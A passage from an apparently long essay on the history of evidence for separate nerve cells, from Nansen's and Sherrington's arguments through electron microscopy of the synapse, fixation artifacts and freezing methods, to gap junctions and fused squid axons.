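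Nansen also looked for joins between the branches of nerve cells. Whenever he thought he had found one, his strongest lenses showed it to be an optical illusion. He did find a few short bridges between neighbouring cells, which he took for remnants of cell division. W. S. Colman had reported joined nerve cells in the spinal cord of a human foetus, but Nansen pointed out that two of the cells had two nuclei each, as dividing cells do. Many of the lobster's nerve cells have only one process, which enters the dotted substance, so they have no dendrites through which they could join.

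All this counted against joins between dendrites, but Nansen was much less definite about the branches of axons. He wrote that he had not observed any communication between them, but that one could hardly expect to in such an intricate tissue, and that he saw no valid objection to its existence. In his summary, he wrote that the fibres of the dotted substance "do not anastomose with each other", but a page later he listed slender fibres that "unite" to form the thicker fibres of the outer nerves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each nerve fibre belongs to one cell. He also agreed with Golgi that dendrites feed the cell, and he thought the web of fibres, not the cell bodies, was the principal seat of nervous activity. Golgi cited him for that opinion in 1906.

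So FENS's title for Nansen is too generous. At the public defence of his thesis on 28 April 1888, an opponent said he had been "too quick in his conclusions", meaning those about function. His anatomical work deserved more credit, but it did not settle the question on which Golgi and Cajal were about to disagree.

### Sherrington and the reflex arc

Charles Sherrington compared conduction along a nerve with conduction through a reflex arc, the path from a sense organ into the spinal cord and out to a muscle. If nerve cells formed one continuous conductor, the two should behave alike, but he found that they differ.

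An impulse that starts in the middle of a nerve fibre travels in both directions, but a reflex runs only from the sensory side to the motor side. If a physiologist stimulates the central end of a cut motor root, impulses enter the spinal cord but none leave by the sensory roots. A reflex also takes longer than conduction along the nerves would explain. Later physiologists found a delay of about 0.5 to 1 millisecond at a single synapse in the spinal cord. In that time, a large nerve fibre that conducts at 100 metres a second would carry an impulse 50 to 100 millimetres, but the path across the grey matter is only a few millimetres long. Reflexes also have their own rhythm. A dog's scratch reflex repeats about four or five times a second even if the skin is stimulated much faster, while a nerve can follow hundreds of stimuli a second.

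Sherrington thought a membrane between one neuron and the next could account for much of this. Thomson quotes him as writing that if such a surface of separation existed, the behaviour of the reflex arc "might be more easily explicable". Sherrington's word for this kind of junction, "synapse", had first appeared in a textbook he wrote with his former teacher Michael Foster.

The delay is the weakest part of the argument. Impulses travel slowly in thin fibres without myelin, at perhaps 1 metre a second or less, so half a millimetre of fine branch could take half a millisecond to cross. A supporter of the reticular theory could attribute the whole delay to the network. One-way conduction was harder for Golgi to explain, because his network was supposed to carry impulses in any direction. If sensory and motor fibres enter the same network, an impulse that arrives by a motor root should be able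 to leave by a sensory one. Golgi could have proposed that the network's junctions conducted in only one direction, but such a network would no longer be very diffuse.

One-way conduction does not prove that cells are separate, however. In 1904, when he was writing *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System*, Sherrington believed that Apáthy and Bethe had superseded Schäfer by showing that jellyfish nerve cells are continuous. French explains that Sherrington connected this with Romanes's observation that waves of contraction can travel either way along a strip of the bell. On this view, a continuous network conducts in both directions and a chain of separate neurons in only one. But Schäfer had been right that the nerve fibres of the jellyfish *Aurelia* are separate, as Sherrington acknowledged in 1935, and these fibres still conduct in both directions. Separate cells can therefore conduct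 in one direction or both, depending on the kind of contact between them.

Besides physiology and histology, Sherrington cited the evidence that degeneration after a cut does not cross from one neuron to another.

Neither Nobel laureate made much use of this work. Berlucchi (2007), in *Riflessioni sull'incontro mancato della neuroistologia di Golgi e Cajal con la neurofisiologia*, suggests that both thought the microscope could answer questions about function without help from physiologists. Cajal had been Sherrington's guest in London in 1894, yet in his last defence of the neuron doctrine, in 1933, he did not mention Sherrington's support for it and used the word "synapse" only once. Golgi treated physiological interpretations as abstractions. In a 1902 letter to Luigi Luciani, one of Italy's leading physiologists, he called Cajal's account of the baskets in the cerebellum a kind of anatomical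 gospel in the service of physiology.

Luciani was at first mildly sympathetic to Golgi, but by the 1923 edition of his textbook he had found a serious objection. People can feel touches at two points on the skin separately, even when the points are only 2 millimetres apart on a fingertip. If the signals from both points enter a network that conducts freely in all directions, it is unclear what keeps them from mixing. Berlucchi similarly writes that fused axons would produce countless short circuits.

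Golgi gave a partial answer, denying that the brain contains sharply bounded areas but accepting that most fibres of a given bundle go to one territory, which merges gradually into the next. This allows for rough localisation, but it is hard to see how it would give a resolution of 2 millimetres. Separate cells alone do not solve the problem, because one axon can contact very many neurons. They make a solution easier, though, since each contact can be weak or strong, and some can inhibit the next cell.

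### From electrical to chemical transmission

If nerve cells are separate, something has to carry the signal between them. In 1921 Otto Loewi, a pharmacologist in Graz, slowed a frog's heart by stimulating its vagus nerve. He transferred fluid from this heart to a second one, which slowed as well. No nerve connected the two hearts, so the first must have released a substance into the fluid, later identified as acetylcholine.

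This clearly demonstrated chemical transmission, but it had little bearing on the reticular theory because the signal passed from nerve to heart muscle. As Sherrington had already remarked, physiologists generally agreed that nerve and muscle cells are not continuous. In 1934 Wilhelm Feldberg and John Gaddum, of Henry Dale's group in London, found that acetylcholine carries the signal in a sympathetic ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells outside the spinal cord. This was closer to the disputed case, since one neuron excites another there. A cell could release a chemical even if it were joined to its neighbour, but there would be little need for the chemical if the impulse could pass directly between them.

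John Eccles, an Australian physiologist who had trained with Sherrington, argued for nearly two decades that transmission was electrical. He thought that nerve cells are separate, not joined in a continuous network, and that current from one crosses the gap to affect the next. In one experiment he applied acetylcholine and prostigmine, a drug that slows acetylcholine's breakdown, to a frog's spinal cord and got negative results. Thomson notes that Eccles took this as evidence against any chemical transmission in the cord, when it excluded at most one substance.

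Eccles also had an electrical theory of inhibition, which he called the Golgi-cell hypothesis after the short-axon cells that Golgi had described. He tested it in New Zealand in 1951 with Lawrence Brock and John Coombs. They pushed a very fine glass tube filled with salt solution into a motor cell in a cat's spinal cord to measure the voltage inside. At rest, the interior was about 70 millivolts negative to the outside. They then stimulated sensory fibres that inhibit the cell. According to the electrical theory, the interior should have become less negative, but it became a few millivolts more negative.

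Brock, Coombs and Eccles published the recordings in 1952, and Eccles gave up his theory. He had already accepted chemical transmission at muscles and in ganglia, and he now accepted it in the spinal cord too. He proposed instead that the inhibitory substance stimulates the pump that removes sodium from the cell. Thomson considers this perhaps as unlikely as the theory Eccles had just abandoned.

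The recordings are also evidence against continuity between neurons, although Eccles did not need them for that purpose. During an impulse, the inside of a nerve fibre becomes roughly 100 millivolts more positive. If the incoming fibre and the motor cell shared one interior, an arriving impulse should first make the motor cell more positive too, so an initial negative response is hard to explain. This evidence covers only inhibitory contacts on one kind of cell, and physiologists later found that some neurons do transmit electrically, through gap junctions.

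Golgi's network included the collaterals that the axon of a motor cell gives off inside the spinal cord before it leaves for the muscle. In 1954 Eccles, Paul Fatt and Kyozo Koketsu found that these collaterals excite small neurons called Renshaw cells by releasing acetylcholine, the same substance that the axon releases at the muscle. This was direct evidence that the collaterals do not simply conduct the impulse into a common net. It also fit Dale's suggestion in the 1930s that the chemical function of a neuron might be the same at all its endings.

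### Shared errors and different targets

Forel, His and Nansen worked separately, but their evidence was not fully independent. All three, like Schäfer, Perroncito and Harrison, used light microscopes, which could not show a 20-nanometre gap. Nansen's preparations also had the weaknesses of the black reaction. Sherrington cited histology and degeneration among his reasons, so adding his argument to Forel's counts some of the same evidence twice. Reflex measurements and recordings from inside cells, however, did not require an image of the contact between cells.

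The methods had different weaknesses, which gives their agreement some value. A failure to stain thin bridges might mislead someone looking at an embryo, but it could not make a reflex run in only one direction. That value is limited, however, because the experiments tested different claims and there were several reticular theories.

| Evidence | Main weakness | What it counted against |
|---|---|---|
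| His: human embryos | The dye may miss thin bridges, and cells may fuse later | Hensen's continuity from the start, weakly |
| Harrison: living cultures | The fibres had no nerve cells to fuse with | Hensen's bridges and the cell-chain theory, strongly |
| Forel: cut fibres | Damage can stop inside a continuous structure | Any fully continuous network, moderately |
| Perroncito: regrowth | It concerns nerves outside the brain and spinal cord | The cell-chain theory, strongly |
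| Schäfer: jellyfish | Gold may miss fine links | Apáthy and Bethe's claims about jellyfish |
| Nansen: invertebrates and hagfish | He left the branches of axons open | Gerlach's joined dendrites, strongly |
| Sherrington: reflexes | One-way conduction does not require a boundary | Golgi's spread of impulses in any direction |
| Eccles: recordings and Renshaw cells | They cover a few kinds of cell in the spinal cord | Golgi's network, at those cells |

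Most of the anatomical work did little to refute Golgi's diffuse nerve network. Harrison and Perroncito showed where fibres come from, which did not test Golgi's claim about where their branches go. Nansen's best evidence was about dendrites, which Golgi already regarded as separate. Forel's result did count against fusion, but Golgi had allowed that the fibres of his network might only touch in places, and such a network is compatible with degeneration that stops at a point of contact.

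Golgi could not so easily give up the idea that impulses pass freely between nerve cells, because he inferred from it that the cells act together and not one by one. Only the physiological experiments tested that directly. Sherrington had already published his argument from reflexes when Golgi and Cajal gave their Nobel lectures in December 1906, but neither of them mentioned the synapse.

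## Electron microscopy of the synapse and its own artifacts

Sherrington inferred a surface of separation between nerve cells from the behaviour of reflexes, but for half a century nobody could see one. An electron microscope can show it because electrons have a far shorter wavelength than light, about 0.005 nanometres when accelerated through 50,000 volts. In the 1950s, imperfect lenses and the tissue itself limited resolution to a few nanometres, but that was enough to separate two membranes 20 nanometres apart. The microscope had existed since the 1930s, and the main obstacle was the lack of a way to prepare brain tissue for it.

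### How the image is made

Electrons need a vacuum and pass only through very thin material, so the specimen must be free of water and very thin. According to *Sanford Louis Palay* (Peters, Rosenbluth and colleagues, 2004), three advances had made suitable sections possible by 1952. George Palade had introduced a buffered solution of osmium tetroxide for fixing tissue, others had found a plastic to embed it in, and Harrison Latta had worked out how to break plate glass into usable knives.

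The microscopist soaks the tissue in osmium tetroxide, which reacts with membrane fats and some proteins and leaves osmium behind. Alcohol then replaces the water in the tissue, and a liquid plastic replaces the alcohol and hardens. The microscopist cuts the hardened block into sections 50 to 100 nanometres thick, about a thousandth the thickness of Golgi's. In the microscope, heavy atoms such as osmium scatter electrons out of the beam, so the places where they collect appear dark. The carbon, hydrogen and oxygen of the tissue scatter much less and hardly stand out from the plastic.

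A dark line in an electron micrograph is a deposit of heavy metal, like a black thread in a Golgi section. Osmium has the advantage of marking the membranes of every cell, where the Golgi stain marks only a few cells, but the sections are so thin that they cut the cells into unconnected outlines. According to Peters and colleagues, one of the method's earliest challenges was working out which part of which cell each outline belonged to.

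### The first pictures of synapses

*Ultrastructure of Two Invertebrate Synapses* (Robertson, 1953), the earliest of these papers, did not report a definite gap. Robertson studied places where giant nerve fibres meet in the crayfish and the squid. He found the contact in thick sections with a light microscope, trimmed the block around it and cut sections about 100 nanometres thick. He then dissolved the plastic and coated the tissue lightly with chromium.

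Each fibre had its own membrane, which he measured at about 30 nanometres thick. In many places the two membranes seemed to fuse into one of double thickness. In others they lay up to several tens of nanometres apart, but he thought fixation and preparation had probably caused the gap. He wrote that it was "impossible to state at present with any degree of certainty" whether the living synapse had such a space. His best estimate was that the interiors of the two fibres were about 60 nanometres apart, the combined thickness of the two membranes.

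Robertson's caution was reasonable, and geometry may explain some of the fusion he saw. An electron micrograph is a projection through the whole thickness of the section. If the cleft is tilted by an angle θ from the direction of the beam, each of its edges shifts sideways by *t* tan θ between the top and bottom of a section of thickness *t*. Once this shift reaches the width of the cleft, the edges overlap in the image and two separate membranes can look fused. For a 20-nanometre cleft, this takes a tilt of just over 11 degrees in a 100-nanometre section and nearly 22 degrees in a 50-nanometre section.

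Sanford Palay, working with Palade at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, saw the synapse more clearly in the rat. He injected osmium tetroxide into the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled space at the back of the brain, because the abducens nucleus, a group of motor neurons, lies close to its surface. One Saturday in August 1953, alone in the laboratory, he saw club-shaped axon endings on the dendrites and cell bodies of these neurons. The endings contained many small vesicles, clustered against the membrane that faced the other cell, and a thin space separated the two membranes. Palay telephoned a colleague, George Pappas. "Fortunately, he was there, or I would have burst," he recalled, as quoted by Peters and colleagues.

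Palade and Palay reported the finding at a meeting of anatomists in 1954. In the same year Eduardo De Robertis and Stanley Bennett described vesicles in the nerve endings of frogs and earthworms. Their full paper, *Some Features of the Submicroscopic Morphology of Synapses in Frog and Earthworm* (De Robertis and Bennett, 1955), gives measurements for the membranes and the gap. Palay extended his work to three regions of the rat's brain in 1956 and found the same plan in all three.

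E. G. Gray, at University College London, studied the cerebral cortex, where the silver stains for axon endings had shown almost nothing. In 1959 he published a short note on spines and a longer account, *Axo-somatic and axo-dendritic synapses of the cerebral cortex* (Gray, 1959). He fixed the tissue with osmium, then added phosphotungstic acid, which contains another heavy metal. He found that axons form synapses on dendritic spines, as Cajal had supposed, and that cortical synapses come in two types. In type 1, common on spines, the receiving membrane has a much thicker dark layer than the opposite membrane, and the cleft is wider than in type 2. In type 2, usual on cell bodies, the two membranes look more alike.

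| Work | Animal and site | What separated the two interiors |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson, 1953 | Giant fibres of crayfish and squid | Two membranes of about 30 nm each; any gap uncertain |
| Palade and Palay, 1954 | Neurons of the rat's brainstem; nerve endings on muscle | Two membranes and a gap, about 20 nm in their pictures of 1955 |
| De Robertis and Bennett, 1955 | Frog sympathetic ganglia; earthworm nerve cord | Two membranes of 7–10 nm and a gap of 10–15 nm |
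| Palay, 1956 | Rat medulla, cerebellum and cerebral cortex | Two membranes and a gap of about 20 nm |
| Gray, 1959 | Rat cerebral cortex, including spines | Two membranes and a gap of about 30 nm (type 1) or 20 nm (type 2) |

The measurements vary by a factor of two or three even without Robertson's. The studies used different animals, types of synapse and preparations. The total distance between the two cell interiors was 24 to 35 nanometres by De Robertis and Bennett's figures, about half Robertson's estimate. Most of the difference is in the membranes, which Robertson's chromium coat and thicker sections may have broadened.

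The later papers all showed two membranes, with a gap between them, separating one cell's interior from the other's. Cajal had argued for such a boundary. The vesicles, on the axon's side of the gap, were also a plausible store for the chemical that carries the signal. In the earthworm, De Robertis and Bennett saw some long vesicles that extended through holes in the axon's membrane. A single still image could not show whether these vesicles were releasing their contents or the osmium had damaged the membranes.

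Electron microscopy also confirmed an observation made by supporters of the reticular theory. In the 1890s Hans Held and Leopold Auerbach had drawn the motor cells of the spinal cord almost covered with axon endings, which Held wrongly thought fused with the cell beneath. Supporters of the neuron doctrine, used to Cajal's sparser pictures in reduced silver, had attributed the dense covering to the preparation. In 1956 Ralph Wyckoff and J. Z. Young found it in electron micrographs. Gray and a colleague later explained that the silver had stained a ring of neurofilaments that only some endings contain, so the rest had been invisible.

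### What a few thin sections left open

A micrograph of a 10-by-10-micrometre area in a section 50 nanometres thick samples 5 cubic micrometres of tissue. A mouse's brain has a volume of roughly half a cubic centimetre, so a hundred such micrographs would show about a billionth of it.

Sampling can still rule out a common structure. If a microscopist examines *n* contacts chosen at random and finds no fusion, the true rate of fusion is probably below 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of finding none is only about 5 percent. With 300 contacts, the limit is 1 percent. That would rule out any theory in which nerve cells generally fuse where they meet, but a neuron with 5,000 contacts could still be fused at 50 of them. No one in the 1950s chose contacts at random, however. Microscopists photographed tissue near a surface, where osmium penetrates well, and picked out places that already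 looked like synapses.

A single section through a contact can also miss a bridge between the two cells. Suppose the contact is 1 micrometre across and contains a bridge 50 nanometres wide. A 50-nanometre section that cuts the contact at a random position will include part of the bridge about one time in ten, since (50 + 50) / (1,000 + 50) is roughly 0.095. To rule out a bridge, the microscopist has to section the whole contact serially and examine every section.

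Golgi's own theory was harder to test, because his network joined axon branches to one another. A Y-shaped outline in a thin section looks the same whether one axon has divided or two have fused. The only way to tell is to follow all three arms through neighbouring sections, ideally back to a cell body. The micrographs of the 1950s were therefore excellent evidence against fusion at the kinds of synapse they showed, but a less direct test of Golgi's network. If that network had been as dense as in his 1906 drawing, axon branches would not be expected to end in separate, vesicle-filled swellings on other cells, but this argument relies on what the network should look like rather than on tracing its fibres.

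### Replacing Golgi's silver with gold

Unlike Golgi sections, electron micrographs showed every membrane in a tiny area but seldom revealed which neuron a given outline belonged to. The obvious way to identify the neuron was to stain it by Golgi's method, draw it under the light microscope and then cut it into ultrathin sections. But the stain fills the cell with solid black silver chromate, which hides the internal structure, including the thick layer on the receiving side of a synapse.

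In 1977 Alfonso Fairén, Alan Peters and Josefina Saldanha published a way round this problem. They treated the stained section with gold chloride, which deposits gold where the silver salt lies, and then dissolved the remaining silver. DeFelipe describes the result as fine gold particles that mark the outline of the cell but leave its contents visible. A dendrite that was black when drawn under the light microscope appears lightly speckled in the electron microscope, and its synapses are visible.

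Gold toning largely removed the need to stain both partners at a contact, because osmium shows the membranes of the unstained cells. A microscopist can also check the endings that worried Golgi by seeing whether the gold stops at a membrane or partway along a branch that continues unfilled.

The combined methods also let researchers match spines to known cells. Gray had seen synapses on spines, but, as DeFelipe points out, these methods gave the first direct proof that they were the same structures as the spines on Golgi-stained neurons. Jon Arellano and colleagues later found that nearly all spines in mouse cortex have at least one synapse, but a small minority have none. The gold does not correct the black reaction's bias toward certain cells, so a cell type that never takes up the silver remains as hard to study as before.

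### The missing space between cells

The microscopists of the 1950s knew that their preparations could mislead them. The Cell Image Library describes Palade's 1953 micrograph of nerve endings in a rat's tongue as mainly of historical interest because it predates glutaraldehyde, which later became the standard fixative for nerve tissue. Osmium fixed pieces of brain slowly and unevenly when they were dropped into it, and the supporting cells called astrocytes swelled. Sarah Luse and Edward Dempsey disagreed with Palay about what the swelling meant. Peters and colleagues write that Palay had a strong intuition for what was real, and that he counted split myelin, swollen astrocytes and large spaces between cells as artifacts.

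To avoid them, he and his colleagues perfused the animal, running the fixative through its blood vessels so that it quickly reached every part of the brain. They published the method in 1962. Palay also insisted on artificial respiration beforehand because it improved preservation, especially of glia. The resulting pictures were much sharper and showed cells packed tightly together, with only narrow clefts between them. Many people came to treat tight packing as a sign of good preservation.

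Physiologists had reason to doubt that the clefts between cells were as narrow as they looked in electron micrographs. A weak current through the brain flows mostly in the fluid outside the cells, and the brain conducts too well for that fluid to be confined to such narrow clefts. When the oxygen supply stops, the resistance rises within minutes. The usual explanation is that the cells can no longer pump out sodium, so salt and water move into them and the space outside shrinks. Fixation might shrink this space in the same way in every brain prepared for microscopy.

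Anthonie van Harreveld, Jane Crowell and S. K. Malhotra tested this in *A Study of Extracellular Space in Central Nervous Tissue by Freeze-Substitution* (1965). They froze mouse cerebellum against a polished silver surface at about −207°C, either within 30 seconds of stopping the circulation or after 8 minutes without oxygen. They then replaced the ice with acetone containing osmium at −85°C. The tissue frozen early had appreciable space between the fine axons of the granule cells. In the tissue frozen late, this space had closed up or shrunk to narrow clefts. Both groups were frozen and treated the same way, so the difference must have arisen in the minutes before freezing. The synaptic cleft in the tissue frozen early had its usual width, which they gave as 25 to 30 nanometres.

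Freezing against cold metal preserves only a layer some 10 to 20 micrometres deep, because further in the water cools slowly enough to form damaging ice crystals. High pressure slows the growth of crystals and extends the usable depth to about 200 micrometres. Natalya Korogod, Carl Petersen and Graham Knott used it on the adult mouse's cortex in *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (2015):

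| | Chemical fixation | High-pressure freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tissue volume outside cells | About 2.5 percent | About 15 percent |
| Share of blood vessel surface covered by astrocytes | About 94 percent | About 63 percent |

The frozen tissue also had a smaller volume of glia and more vesicles docked at the membrane, ready for release. Swelling now seems to account for much of the astrocyte wrapping around the brain's blood vessels, which textbooks had long described as almost complete.

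Korogod and colleagues had to cut out a piece of brain before freezing it, so some water may have entered the cells first, and their estimate of 15 percent extracellular space could still be too low. Measurements in living animals, based on how fast a small ion spreads from a fine pipette, usually give about 20 percent. In 2006, Robert Thorne and Charles Nicholson injected particles of different sizes into the cortex of living rats and timed their spread. They estimated that the gaps between cells were 38 to 64 nanometres wide, at least twice the width estimated from fixed tissue.

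Palay's intuition was therefore half right. The ragged holes in badly fixed brain tissue were artifacts, but the near-total absence of space between cells in well-fixed tissue was also an artifact.

### Flattened vesicles

One distortion, the flattening of synaptic vesicles, proved useful. After an aldehyde has fixed the tissue, the vesicles can still gain or lose water until osmium fixes them. They stay round in a weak salt solution, but some shrink and flatten in a strong one. In 1965 Koji Uchizono found round vesicles in excitatory endings and flattened ones in inhibitory endings in the cerebellum, where physiologists already knew which axons excite and which inhibit. Marc Colonnier, who worked with Gray, linked round vesicles in the cortex to type 1 synapses and flattened ones to type 2. Anatomists still use these features to guess what a synapse does.

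The link has exceptions, and some published pictures of inhibitory endings show no flattening, perhaps because the solutions were too weak. Chang-Lu Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiation and Characterization of Excitatory and Inhibitory Synapses by Cryo-electron Tomography and Correlative Microscopy*, examined cultured neurons frozen without fixative and found round and elongated vesicles at both kinds of synapse, with elongated ones more common at inhibitory synapses. Strong solutions therefore seem to exaggerate a difference that already exists.

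### Why the cleft survived

Van Harreveld still treated his frozen tissue with osmium and acetone and embedded it in plastic, so it could have had several of the same artifacts as ordinary preparations. Benoît Zuber and colleagues (2005) avoided all three in *The mammalian central nervous synaptic cleft contains a high density of periodically organized complexes*. They froze slices of rat hippocampus under high pressure, cut the frozen tissue into sections about 70 nanometres thick and kept these below −170°C in the microscope. They added no metal, so the contrast came from the tissue's own density.

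The two membranes and the cleft between them were still there, but the cleft held more material than the interior of the cells, arranged in complexes that crossed it at intervals of about 8.2 nanometres. Conventional preparations had shown some dark material in the cleft, which Gray had described at his type 1 synapses, but gave little idea of how much there was. These complexes do not restore the reticular theory, because proteins that cross between two membranes hold the cells together without joining their interiors.

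They may also help explain why the cleft changed so much less than the space around it. Gray noticed that where his blocks had torn, the thickened membrane of the receiving cell often stayed attached to the axon's ending even though the rest of that cell broke away. Something in the cleft was strong enough to resist the tear. Neighbouring membranes elsewhere have fewer such attachments, so a swelling cell can push into the fluid between them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody established it in 1959 by comparing the two spaces.

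The exact width of the synaptic cleft remains harder to establish than its existence. Dehydration can shrink the cleft, its width differs between the two types of synapse, and the result depends on whether one measures from the inner edge of each membrane or from its middle. With membranes 7 nanometres thick, that choice changes the result by 7 nanometres. Frozen sections also leave the width uncertain, because the knife compresses them in the direction of the cut and makes a cleft lying across that direction appear too narrow.

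None of these errors would turn one continuous interior into two cells. To do that, the preparation would have to create a complete membrane on each side of a gap, in the same place every time, with vesicles on only one side. Poor fixation more often breaks membranes, which makes separate cells look joined. The methods also agree despite having different sources of error. Osmium could deposit metal in the wrong place, but Zuber's sections contained no osmium. Ice or the knife could distort Zuber's sections but did not affect Palay's.

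### Are thin axons naturally beaded?

Freezing has done less to settle the shape of thin axons. Textbooks usually draw an axon without myelin as a tube with occasional swellings where it forms synapses. In *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function* (2024), Jacqueline Griswold, Shigeki Watanabe and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported many smaller swellings unrelated to synapses. In mouse neurons frozen under high pressure, beads about 200 nanometres wide alternated with stretches about 60 nanometres wide.

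Watanabe's explanation is that others had missed the beads because standard preparation dries the tissue, which he compared to turning a grape into a raisin, whereas freezing keeps its shape. The direction of the cut may also have helped to hide them. In cross-section, a beaded axon appears as a small or larger circle depending on where the knife passes, so a bundle of them looks like a mixture of thin and thick tubes. Nansen's "dotted substance" had posed the same kind of problem in the 1880s.

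The team also proposed a physical explanation for the beads. A membrane under tension tends to reduce its area, and a narrow tube can do this by gathering its contents into beads, while the membrane's stiffness resists sharp bends. Their computer model of these forces produced beads. The beads changed when the team altered the salt concentration of the solution, removed cholesterol from the membrane, or blocked a protein that helps to tense the cell's outer layer. Removing cholesterol also slowed the impulses.

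Critics doubt that healthy axons look like this. Christophe Leterrier, who studies the internal skeleton of axons at Aix-Marseille University, told *Science* in December 2024 that the axon is neither a perfect tube nor the accordion shape in these pictures. Stretching, lack of oxygen and dilute solutions can also make axons bead, and Matthew Budde and Joseph Frank argued in 2010 that beading explains a change seen in brain scans soon after a stroke. Neurons in a dish or a freshly cut slice may already be under stress when they are frozen, and freezing would then accurately preserve the shape of an injured axon.

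The membrane experiments are good evidence that tension and salt concentration affect the beads, but this would be expected whether the beads are natural or produced by preparation. If a change of solution can reshape an axon, handling before freezing might too. The case for natural beads is stronger where they appear in tissue prepared in several ways, but all of that tissue has to be removed from the animal before high-pressure freezing.

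Images of living axons would be better evidence. An ordinary light microscope can't provide them, since even the beads are close to its resolution limit of about 200 nanometres. Ronan Chéreau and colleagues (2017) imaged thin axons in living slices of hippocampus with super-resolution microscopy that uses a second laser beam to overcome that limit. They found that axon diameters vary widely and increase after heavy firing. This is evidence against a rigid tube, but it does not establish a regular string of beads. In such tissue the method resolves about 50 to 60 nanometres at best, which is about the width of the narrow stretches that Griswold and colleagues reported. It would therefore tend to make those stretches look thicker, and the beads less pronounced, than they are.

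## Real continuity between nerve cells

By the end of the 1950s, electron microscopists had found two membranes and a gap at the vertebrate synapses they had studied closely, and most physiologists accepted that a chemical carries the signal across. In the same years, researchers began to find exceptions. Some nerve cells pass current directly to one another, some share a single axon, and in at least one animal several neurons lie inside one continuous membrane. These cases join cells to very different degrees, but all of them contradict a strict neuron doctrine, in which every nerve cell is separate from every other.

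### Current across a crayfish synapse

Edwin Furshpan and David Potter found the first clear case in Bernard Katz's laboratory at University College London. They studied the neurons that make a crayfish flip its tail to escape. Giant fibres run along the animal's nerve cord and excite motor fibres in the abdomen, which drive the muscles. The giant fibres are easy to work on because they are large. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (Herberholz, 2022) gives their diameter in adults as 100 to 200 micrometres near the brain.

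Furshpan and Potter placed electrodes inside the fibres on both sides of the junction. An impulse in the giant fibre affected the motor fibre after about 0.12 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 to 1 millisecond at a chemical synapse in the spinal cord. This left little time for a chemical to be released and take effect. They concluded that current flowed directly from one cell into the other. Hall, Landis and Mains recall in *Edwin J. Furshpan* (2022) that people regarded the idea as "almost heretical" in 1957, when the first short report appeared. The full papers followed in 1959.

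The junction acted like a diode, letting positive current flow only from the giant fibre to the motor fibre. A positive pulse passed from the giant fibre to the motor fibre but not back, and a negative pulse passed easily from the motor fibre to the giant fibre. Making the giant fibre more positive or the motor fibre more negative drives positive current towards the motor fibre.

One-way conduction had been among Sherrington's main reasons for expecting a surface between neurons, and here it occurred through a direct electrical link, without a chemical messenger. It also showed that the two fibres were not simply continuous, because an open tube would let current through equally well in both directions.

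Most electrical synapses conduct in both directions. *A structural and functional comparison of gap junction channels composed of connexins and innexins* describes one-way junctions as rare and attributes those in the fruit fly's escape system to different channel proteins on the two sides. In the crayfish, the asymmetry appears too quickly to be explained by the usual voltage-controlled closing of the channels.

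In Robertson's unclear micrographs of 1953, some of which came from crayfish giant fibres, the two membranes often seemed to fuse. Tilted sections can produce that appearance, but in some cases the membranes may really have been very close. At an electrical synapse they are only about 2 to 4 nanometres apart, a gap that sections 100 nanometres thick would rarely have shown.

### Why a gap junction leaves two cells

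The current passes through a gap junction, a cluster of protein channels joining the interiors of two cells. Early electron micrographs made the membranes there look fused, and for some years people called many of these contacts "tight junctions". In 1967 Jean-Paul Revel and Morris Karnovsky soaked mouse heart and liver in a solution of lanthanum, a heavy metal that fills the space outside cells. The lanthanum formed a thin dark line between the two membranes, which showed that they were separate. The line was interrupted by a regular array of pale particles, which were the channels bridging the gap.

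Each cell supplies half of every channel, and the two halves dock end to end. In vertebrates, each half consists of six connexin proteins. Invertebrates use a different protein family, the innexins. *The interplay between electrical and chemical synaptogenesis* explains that ions and small metabolites can pass through. The pore is about 1.2 to 2 nanometres wide, too narrow for most proteins and far too narrow for a mitochondrion.

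| | Chemical synapse | Gap junction | Fused axons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two membranes | About 20 nm | About 2–4 nm | None, because there is one membrane |
| What moves directly between the interiors | Nothing | Ions and small molecules | Any contents, including proteins and organelles |
| Nuclei | Each cell keeps its own | Each cell keeps its own | Several cell bodies share one axon |

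A gap junction therefore makes cells continuous for ions and contiguous for nearly everything else. The two cells also keep different voltages. If the first cell changes by *V*₁, the steady change in the second is

*V*₂ = *V*₁ × *R*₂ / (*R*₂ + *R*ⱼ),

where *R*₂ is the resistance of the second cell's membrane and *R*ⱼ that of the junction. With plausible values for cortical neurons of 100 and 1,000 megohms, the ratio is 100 / 1,100, or about 0.09. A steady change of 10 millivolts in one cell produces 0.9 millivolts in the other. Brief impulses shrink even more, because the second cell's membrane takes time to charge. In two fused cell bodies, *R*ⱼ would be close to zero and the voltages nearly equal.

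Physiologists often test for gap junctions by injecting a dye with small molecules. Herberholz shows Lucifer Yellow spreading from one giant neuron of a crayfish into the corresponding neuron in the next segment, and from a neuron on one side of the body into its partner on the other. The black reaction would probably have missed these links. Silver ions could enter a gap junction's pore, but the black deposit begins as granules about 10 nanometres across, at least five times the pore's width. So a black cell beside a clear one is not evidence that the two are electrically separate.

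### Electrical synapses in mammals

Gap junctions link neurons in many parts of the mammalian brain, including the retina, hippocampus, thalamus and inferior olive, a group of cells that sends fibres to the cerebellum. In 1999 Mario Galarreta and Shaul Hestrin recorded from pairs of neighbouring neurons in slices of rat cortex. About two-thirds of the pairs of fast-spiking cells, a common inhibitory type, were electrically coupled, but these cells were rarely coupled to other types. Jay Gibson, Michael Beierlein and Barry Connors reported similar results in the same year.

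These percentages cannot be generalised to the whole cortex, because most cortical neurons are excitatory and physiologists seldom find coupling between mature excitatory cells. Nobody has a reliable count of electrical synapses for a whole mammalian brain. Small gap junctions are hard to recognise in the large sets of electron micrographs that anatomists use to count chemical synapses, so a low count could partly reflect the method.

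Coupling is more widespread in embryos. In 1966 Furshpan, Potter and Edwin Lennox found that nearly all the cells of a developing squid were electrically connected, and Hall and colleagues describe such junctions as widespread when neurons are first forming synapses. Golgi therefore had better reason than his opponents supposed to doubt that embryonic nerve cells are unconnected, although these connections run through pores between separate cells.

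### Shared axons in squid and worms

In the 1930s J. Z. Young showed that each of the giant axons running to the squid's mantle, the muscular wall of its body, is formed from the fused axons of several hundred small neurons. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used these fused axons for the experiments behind their 1952 theory of the nerve impulse, which is now the standard account.

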